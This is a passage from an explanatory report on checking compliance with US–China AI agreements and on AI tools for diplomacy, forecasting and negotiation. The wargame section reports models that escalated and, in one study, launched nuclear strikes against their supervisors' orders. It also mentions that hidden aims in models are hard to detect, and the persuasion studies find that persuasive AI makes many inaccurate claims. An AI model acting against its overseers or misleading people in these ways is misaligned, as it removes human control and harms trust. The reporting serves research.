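**Interviews and whistleblowers.** OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with contributing to Gemini. A secret project of that size would involve many people who might reveal it. Inspectors could meet staff regularly in private, limit their questions to an agreed list and reward staff who report violations. These methods would work least well where the state punishes disclosure severely.

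Progress on the technical methods depends largely on money. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on one leading family of devices, and another $2 million to $10 million expected for related work in 2025. Both sums are tiny compared with what companies spend on AI. If governments began five years of serious effort in January 2027, they would finish around the start of 2032, well before the median expert expects AGI but after Hassabis expects it.

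### How several weak checks add up

Together, several weak checks can have a high chance of catching a violation. If six independent checks each have a 30% chance of catching a particular violation, the chance that all six miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one catches it is about 88%.

The total is lower if the checks tend to fail together. Suppose that half of all violators are careless, and each check has a 55% chance of catching them. The other half are careful, and each check has only a 5% chance. Each check still catches 30% of violators on average, but the totals change:

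| Violator | Chance per check | Chance that at least one of six succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 55% | 99% |
| Careful | 5% | 26% |
| Average of the two | 30% | 63% |

If the checks all worked or all failed together, the total would be just 30%. Inspectors should therefore combine methods that fail for different reasons. Two sensors from the same factory could share a flaw, but a sensor and a whistleblower probably would not.

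Adding checks also helps only if they cover the violation a state would choose. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors have an 88% chance of noticing forbidden work in a declared data centre but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden one, a government should assume a 40% chance of catching a rival that cheats.

How high the chance needs to be depends on the stakes. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses a standard formula in which cheating pays only if the chance of being caught is below

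gain / (gain + penalty).

If cheating successfully is worth 100 and being caught means a loss of 400, any chance of detection above 20% is enough to deter it. If a leader believes superintelligence is worth 1,000, the chance has to exceed 71%, so the 63% in the example would not be enough. Harsher penalties can make up for weak detection, but only if the cheater believes others will impose them.

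More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of the six checks has a 5% chance per year of wrongly accusing a state that has kept the agreement, the chance of at least one false accusation in a given year is 26%. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, a temporary pause of the suspect computers and finally partial penalties. The planned incident channel between Washington and Beijing could carry the request for clarification.

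### A complete draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people kept using existing AI.

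Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that every other country could join. The two would initially be the only members of its Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. Scher and colleagues want worldwide coverage because they think a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries did.

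The agreement limits training compute, concentrations of chips and research:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| More than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, in one place | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines the checks | Banned |

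These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about four times the computation allowed. The cap on chips is equivalent to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so many universities and ordinary companies would have to move their computers to monitored sites. The two caps are consistent, since 16 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would need about five years to reach the training cap of 10²⁴ operations.

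Coalition members would find existing chips through company reports, intelligence, electricity records and short-notice inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Governments would check the research ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think checking the ban is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

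Enforcement starts with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting a project by other means. Brundage argued that a threat of sabotage is less destabilising when it backs up clear rules, and this agreement would set such rules.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for the agreement, and that it would mean giving up the American lead and some of AI's benefits. They therefore suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They also argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies these sacrifices. People who think the danger is much smaller will probably prefer a looser agreement, which would also be easier to verify. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four limit total training compute, with maximums ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

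### Objections and replies

**Better methods keep reducing the compute that dangerous AI needs.** Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, so inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. They therefore propose banning some research. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that inspectors who monitor known chips can't rule out research in secret data centres. The ban would also require governments to watch what scientists work on, which many people would object to even if the ban worked.

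Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They suggest that inspectors could instead monitor the most advanced systems long enough for societies to prepare defences before others catch up. This more modest aim is better suited to what verification can do, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks that no defence against superintelligence is possible.

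**Inspectors might miss hidden facilities.** Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding them to be the first part of verification to fail as compute needs fall. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because of their unusual cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all of the few below it. But 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft agreement's training limit in about three days, so satellites alone could not enforce that limit.

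Parshall's reply is to look at electricity use. Sixteen H100 chips and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Utilities already find smaller loads. Sacramento's utility flagged customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts. In British Columbia, where cannabis growers committed most of the electricity theft, the utility used power measurements to reduce theft by over 80%.

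Parshall also calculated how many random inspections would be needed to find a covert project. If the project used 130 of about 235,000 candidate sites in the United States, around 5,400 visits over two years would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. But Parshall's estimate is for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Detecting a run of 10²⁵ operations, which is still ten times the draft agreement's limit, could require about 24,000 visits a year.

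These calculations assume that inspectors can trust the electricity data. An American agency could use the method against a company breaking the law. It would be much less useful against a cheating foreign government, because that government might control the meters, the records and the inspectors.

**China would probably refuse to open its models to outsiders.** Chatham House expects this, and American companies would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors either. The Asia Society warns that concerns about access, verification and security could undermine the new talks between the US and Chinese governments.

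A neutral data centre could let China prove that it was complying with an agreement without showing anyone its models. But Chinese officials would have to believe that the centre was secure against American intelligence agencies, and nobody has yet built one for this purpose.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes a less demanding alternative, "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would test its own models and share selected information with the other on new threats and on how to detect dangerous capabilities. This could start without inspections and would help both countries notice danger. But neither could confirm that the other was acting on what it found, so the arrangement would not be enough to support a limit that required major sacrifices.

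Chinese experts may be willing to discuss more. On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on the possibilities and limits of checking shared safety commitments. They recommend research on verification that both countries can trust, and say the methods vary in maturity. The paper doesn't commit China's government to anything, but joint research would let engineers from both countries find flaws in a verification device before either government had to rely on it.

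### AI as an inspector

Inspectors could use AI to search satellite images, electricity records and computer logs for anything suspicious. AI could also examine the most sensitive material. Baker and colleagues compare three kinds of auditor for a model and its training records. A fixed program can run only the tests thought of in advance. A human can follow up an odd result but will remember the secrets. An AI agent could follow up as a human would, and the operators could then erase its memory.

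Both governments would have to trust the AI agent inspecting them. If an American company had trained it, Chinese officials might fear that it would leak their secrets or overlook American violations, and the Americans would have the same fears about a Chinese agent. Letting both sides examine the agent would give them only limited reassurance, because current methods can't reliably show whether a model has hidden aims.

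Rivals could reduce the need for trust by each supplying an agent. Both agents would work inside the neutral data centre, and each could report only "compliant", "not compliant" or "unclear". This restriction would limit what an agent could leak, but it wouldn't stop an agent from making false accusations. If the reports differed, human inspectors would investigate.

Baker and colleagues also suggest that AI could make it easier to prove mathematically that software or a chip design does what its makers say. A simple program that both countries have examined can check such a proof, so neither has to trust the AI that wrote it. These proofs could make monitoring devices more trustworthy, but they would not settle whether a model is dangerous, because nobody can yet state that question precisely enough to prove an answer.

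AI may also weaken whistleblowing, one of the methods closest to ready. If developers need fewer people to build a model, fewer people will know about a violation and be able to report it.

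## Whether AI can help people decide and negotiate better

Optimists expect AI to help people notice dangers, reach agreements between governments and run a government. If they are right, people should get better at governing as AI becomes more capable. Researchers have tested parts of this claim, mostly on members of the public. AI has done well at several narrow tasks, but it has also been good at persuading people of falsehoods, and AI models playing national leaders have often escalated simulated crises.

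### Finding common ground

The best-known experiment comes from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who reason together under fair conditions will come to agree. Groups of about five British residents used it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each discussion had four steps:

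1. Each member privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them.
3. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings and shows the group the leading statements, and the members vote for one.
4. Members criticise the winner in private, the system writes revised versions, and the group votes again.

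In 75 groups, the researchers compared the machine's first statements with those of a human mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants who had been given some training and promised a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine would do better than a professional mediator.

The discussions also left people less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the share of a group on one side of a question minus the share on the other, and it rose by about eight percentage points. This is equivalent to a group moving from 80–20 to 84–16, with roughly one person in 25 changing sides. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. In a separate assembly of 200 people representative of the British population, opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions, but not on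 Brexit, where people's views were probably most entrenched.

Unlike rival governments, the participants in these groups had no secrets to protect and gave nothing up by endorsing a statement. American and Chinese officials can already write statements that both governments accept, as they did in September 2026. They have more trouble agreeing on definitions and duties, and a system that searches for the most widely acceptable wording might well produce something vague.

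Later work has mostly examined the idea's limits. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, argue that AI mediation could let large groups deliberate while giving each person an equal voice, but that it needs further technical and empirical work first. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still read, write and come back, so human attention limits how far the method can grow. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's objection that Habermas never meant consensus to be the goal of deliberation. Some groups are much less willing to accept an AI mediator, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026).

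The Habermas Machine used a fairly small model that researchers had trained for the task, and it seemed to do better than a larger, newer model that they had only given instructions. This suggests that better AI may not automatically improve governance, and that someone may also need to adapt it to the task.

### Forecasting

AI has made its clearest gains in forecasting. Metaculus regularly compares the ten best AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, as Wilson reported in December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but 20 points a year before that.

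Metaculus bases these scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. If the professionals gave the right answer a 60% chance, bots trailing them by 20 points would give it roughly 49%, and bots trailing by 0.26 points would give it roughly 59.8%.

Bots have also improved in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot run by Metaculus came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring of 2026. In September, AI systems took the top two places, according to AFP. These were different bots, so the jump partly reflects how much work their makers put into them.

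A second contest is less conclusive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* relies on a leaderboard that compares AI directly with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters are given the market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard had reliably beaten that price, and 442 had done worse. An official could have done at least as well on those questions by copying the price. But the superforecasters did not reliably beat it either, and many questions that governments care about have no market.

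Cheap AI forecasts as good as a professional's could help governments notice dangers. An agency could ask thousands of questions a week about chip shipments, troop movements or accidents at AI companies, and have people investigate the answers that changed suddenly. But researchers have shown that AI is accurate mainly on questions that resolve within months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Nobody can yet score a forecast of whether a treaty signed in 2027 would prevent a disaster in 2035. The arrival of AGI also has few precedents to learn from. On diplomacy, Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, similarly says in Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) that AI tools will not be useful in a truly unprecedented crisis.

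### Negotiation and mediation

Negotiators often hide what they want because the other side could exploit it, so they miss deals that both sides would prefer. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested an AI go-between as a remedy. Pairs of Americans negotiated the sale of a web address. After each pair reached a deal, the AI interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised one, which took effect only if both accepted it.

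Pairs of negotiators adopted the AI go-between's revised deal 87% of the time. People who had used the go-between rated their final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who had negotiated without it. The AI rarely changed the price and mostly added terms that the pairs had not thought to include. An older computer system worked out improvements from preferences that negotiators had entered as numbers, but only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal ended up with a better one. The tasks were different, but language models seem to have made this kind of help more useful.

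The timing of disclosure matters. A buyer with an urgent deadline will hide it while negotiating the price, because the seller could use it to demand more. After they agree on a price, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too. The United States and China could try this with their agreement to set up an AI incident channel, by letting a go-between suggest what should count as an incident.

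But governments would take a greater risk than the people in the experiment. A state's secrets stay valuable after a deal because the state will have to bargain with its rival again and might have to fight it. The experiment also enforced every deal automatically, so it could not test whether a go-between would help with the commitment problem.

AI may also calm angry people. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played a seller whose customer wanted a refund for a basketball jersey and had posted a bad review. An AI played the customer. Some disputes had a mediator, either an AI or one of 50 people recruited online. The AI mediators were significantly better than the human ones at reducing negative emotion, and they suggested more trade-offs. There was only marginal evidence that they also helped people find better deals. As with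 the Habermas Machine, the human mediators were novices.

AI does much worse when judged against professional standards. The Institute for Integrated Transitions, which advises countries emerging from conflict, asked six leading AI systems for advice on three real conflicts and scored the answers on ten dimensions. The institute's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports that the systems had improved in a year, but none reached the pass mark of 50 points.

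Letting AI bargain on a government's behalf looks riskier than using it as a go-between. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers. Yang and Nyarko cite other research in which people exploited AI negotiators by being persistent and giving them manipulative instructions. A foreign ministry would have good reason to try the same tactics on a rival's AI.

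Diplomats have begun to use AI, mainly to cope with the volume of information:

- During Libya's peace process in late 2020, UN staff consulted thousands of Libyans through Remesh, a platform that collects and analyses opinions, Business Standard reports. It worked on basic phones and in local dialects.
- In July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries tried AI support at a meeting in Bonn. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) explains that delegates can face more than 120 agenda items and 100,000 pages of material.
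- CSIS built a program called Strategic Headwinds to look for possible terms for ending the war in Ukraine. It trained the model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news reports of each side's position, according to WBGO (2025).
- Harvard's Belfer Center has started a project called MOVE 37 on using AI in diplomatic negotiations, which Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) describes.

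These cases show that diplomats are interested in AI and that it can reach people whom a peace process would otherwise miss. They are weak evidence that AI leads to better agreements, because there were no similar talks without it to compare them with. CSIS's *AI and the Future of Mediation* observes that mediation teams are often small, with little time or secure analytical support, and that building trust between the parties remains part of their job. An AI that summarises documents would free some of their time for building trust, which may be its most realistic contribution in the near future.

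### Work inside government

Most officials use AI for more ordinary tasks. Business Standard reports that the US State Department, for example, uses it to translate and summarise documents. In the largest trial of such tools, about 20,000 British civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months in late 2024. The Government Digital Service reported in 2025 that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of their working time.

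The participants had estimated those savings themselves. Britain's Department for Business and Trade looked more closely by having some of its staff carry out set tasks. Those with Copilot summarised reports faster and better than those without it, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and with more mistakes. The department found no solid evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. Newer models would probably do better with the spreadsheets, so this result is more useful as a guide to testing such tools than as a measure of what they can do now.

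US federal agencies' use of generative AI has grown quickly from a low base. The US Government Accountability Office found that 11 agencies reported 282 uses in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. These figures are old by the standards of AI, and a "use" could be anything from a small pilot to a system that thousands of people rely on.

Using AI to speed up paperwork leads to a faster decision only if the paperwork is causing the delay. AI might have helped the American drug regulator read the Covid vaccine data sooner, but it could not have shortened a legal notice period of 15 days. A better summary of the bill won't resolve a disagreement between senators about whether federal law should override state law. Governments would have to change some of their procedures to benefit from AI's speed, and some of those procedures exist to give the public time to object.

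### Persuasion and accuracy

AI that can explain a policy well can also argue for a bad one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults, then checked 466,769 of the claims the models made.

The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. Instructing a model to rely on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be persuasive, but it also made the model less accurate. With one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. When the researchers combined everything that made AI more persuasive, about 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

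The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims. That is mildly good news, because a developer might be able to remove the errors and keep a model's ability to explain.

AI now persuades people better than expert humans do in text conversations. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared in advance. AI still changed people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, which again suggests that it comes from volume.

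People's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single conversation therefore does little lasting damage, though a campaign could repeat it just before a vote.

These experiments concern voters, but officials who rely on an AI adviser could have the same difficulty. A long, confident briefing full of factual claims may persuade a minister whether or not the claims are true. Governments would need to judge AI advice by something other than how convincing it sounds, such as the accuracy of the AI's past forecasts.

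### AI models in simulated crises

Officials may be most likely to use AI when they have little time, so it matters how AI models behave in a crisis. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), had five models run countries in a simulated world. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found similar results for 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders.

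In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. There were 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

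| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | At least threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war. Both times it reached all-out war, a random accident built into the game had turned an already extreme action into a worse one. But no model ever made even a minor concession, although eight of the available actions involved conceding something. The most they did was stop fighting and return to their starting positions.

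GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne can't completely separate the effect of the deadlines from the other features of those scenarios. The result is still worrying for an AI race, because leaders may see the race as a contest with a deadline and a single winner.

A smaller experiment suggests that the rules of the game explain much of the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players avoided war, including when one side received extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let players describe their own moves, whereas Payne's models chose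 from a list, and they don't know which difference mattered.

If the goal an AI is given affects its advice, a government could make that advice safer by asking how to end a crisis on acceptable terms instead of how to win it. But people tend to ask for what they want, so a leader who wants to win may ask for a plan to win and get one.

The newest test used many more trials, with Scale AI and CSIS collecting about 380,000 responses from eight leading models to 151 nuclear policy scenarios. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (3 December 2026) reports that when the models had to decide how far to escalate a conflict, some chose a nuclear option about 23% of the time and others only 8%. The researchers also asked escalation questions five times each, and on average the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of them, so an official who asked once could easily mistake a chance answer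 for firm advice.

The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear option in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Scale AI points out that this could be a bias or a reasonable response to the two countries' different positions.

A small informal test left less room for the second explanation. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same scenario several times, changing only the countries' names. The model had to decide whether to destroy an enemy missile battery, killing 1,000 civilians, to save 1,000 on its own side. It struck China in 10 of 12 trials when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China. A larger model from the same company did not show the pattern when Fitoussi varied the victims' nationality, so the pattern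 isn't inevitable in AI.

These studies do not show that AI would make real leaders more aggressive. Leaders can reject advice, and the models in Payne's games were not the best available by December 2026. Payne also did not have people play the same games. Another study he cites compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) concludes that AI-run wargames should not inform policy or crisis response unless someone has made an auditable case that they are safe, and that for now they are best used to find weaknesses in the models. That seems sensible, since small changes in the question can change the models' answers so much.

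### From better tools to better government

An AI tool can help leaders only if they want its help and act on it. Yang and Nyarko describe an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2026) in which more than 200 people could negotiate with AI help. Participants preferred an adviser that left them in control, although they did better when the AI negotiated for them. Heads of government are likely to have an even stronger preference for control, and they may be right to, because AI negotiators can be exploited.

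An invented example illustrates how much depends on leaders' willingness to act. Suppose a government notices half of all serious dangers in time and acts on 30% of the warnings it receives, so it deals with 15% of the dangers. If AI helped it notice 90% of them, it would deal with 27%. If it still noticed only half but acted on 60% of the warnings, it would deal with 30%. After the July 2026 break-in, American officials had plenty of information and still passed no law, so better warnings alone might have changed little.

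More information can make decisions worse. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis and amplify their blind spots. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had a single alarming signal to doubt. An officer today might also have to doubt a hundred pages of plausible AI analysis based on the same faulty signal.

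Rivals would also need to trust the tool. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS told WBGO that one algorithm might escalate and another de-escalate depending on who built it, and results like Fitoussi's give Chinese officials a concrete reason to reject an American model as a mediator. Either side can refuse the proposals of a go-between like the one Yang and Nyarko tested, so the two governments would not have to trust its judgement, but they would still have to trust it with their secrets. They could run it in the kind of neutral data centre that engineers have proposed for verification, if one is built.

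People can do more now about timing than about the other obstacles. Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill and Moorhouse work, argues in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that people should speed up particular uses of AI instead of waiting for general progress to produce them. It prioritises tools that help people foresee and understand new problems, help groups such as companies and countries work together, or address specific risks, for example by automating safety research. Speeding up a protective tool even slightly could matter if it then arrives before the danger it protects against.

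*AI tools for existential security* recommends practical steps such as collecting the data these tools need, building forecasting systems and winning institutions' support early. The experiments support these recommendations. Specialised training improved the Habermas Machine more than a larger model would have, and in the 2025 persuasion study, differences in training after the first stage mattered more than a tenfold increase in computing power. Developers can therefore choose to some extent which abilities come first. So far persuasion has been easier to develop than diplomacy, because a company can test persuasion on thousands of volunteers within weeks, whereas few diplomats have time to take part in experiments.

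Adoption takes time as well. If a good negotiating tool became possible in early 2028 and governments took two years to test it and approve it for classified material, officials would have it in 2030, after Hassabis expects AGI. Governments could save much of that time by running trials with today's models, even if they are not yet good enough to rely on. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* includes coordination tools in its list of things people could start building now.

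Some tools would help opponents of an agreement at least as much as its supporters. If both sides of an American debate about a treaty with China had equally persuasive AI, the opponents would still have the easier task, because 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty. In their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues write that when everyone has access to persuasive AI, power could shift to the companies that decide which positions their models can be used to argue for. Those companies would have a direct interest in any treaty that limited them.

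Better forecasts could also make a government either more or less cautious. One that learned its rival was further behind than it had feared might feel able to slow down. If it learned that the rival was close, it might cut back on precautions, as the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* do. The benefits might be unequal. Reddie notes that the United States publishes far more about itself than its adversaries do, which gives them better material for training AI to predict American behaviour.

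Governments and funders who want agreements could therefore favour tools that are of little use for anything else. A confidential go-between does almost nothing for someone who wants no deal, because either party can reject its proposals. A persuasive chatbot, by contrast, works equally well for anyone who pays for it, whether or not they want an agreement.
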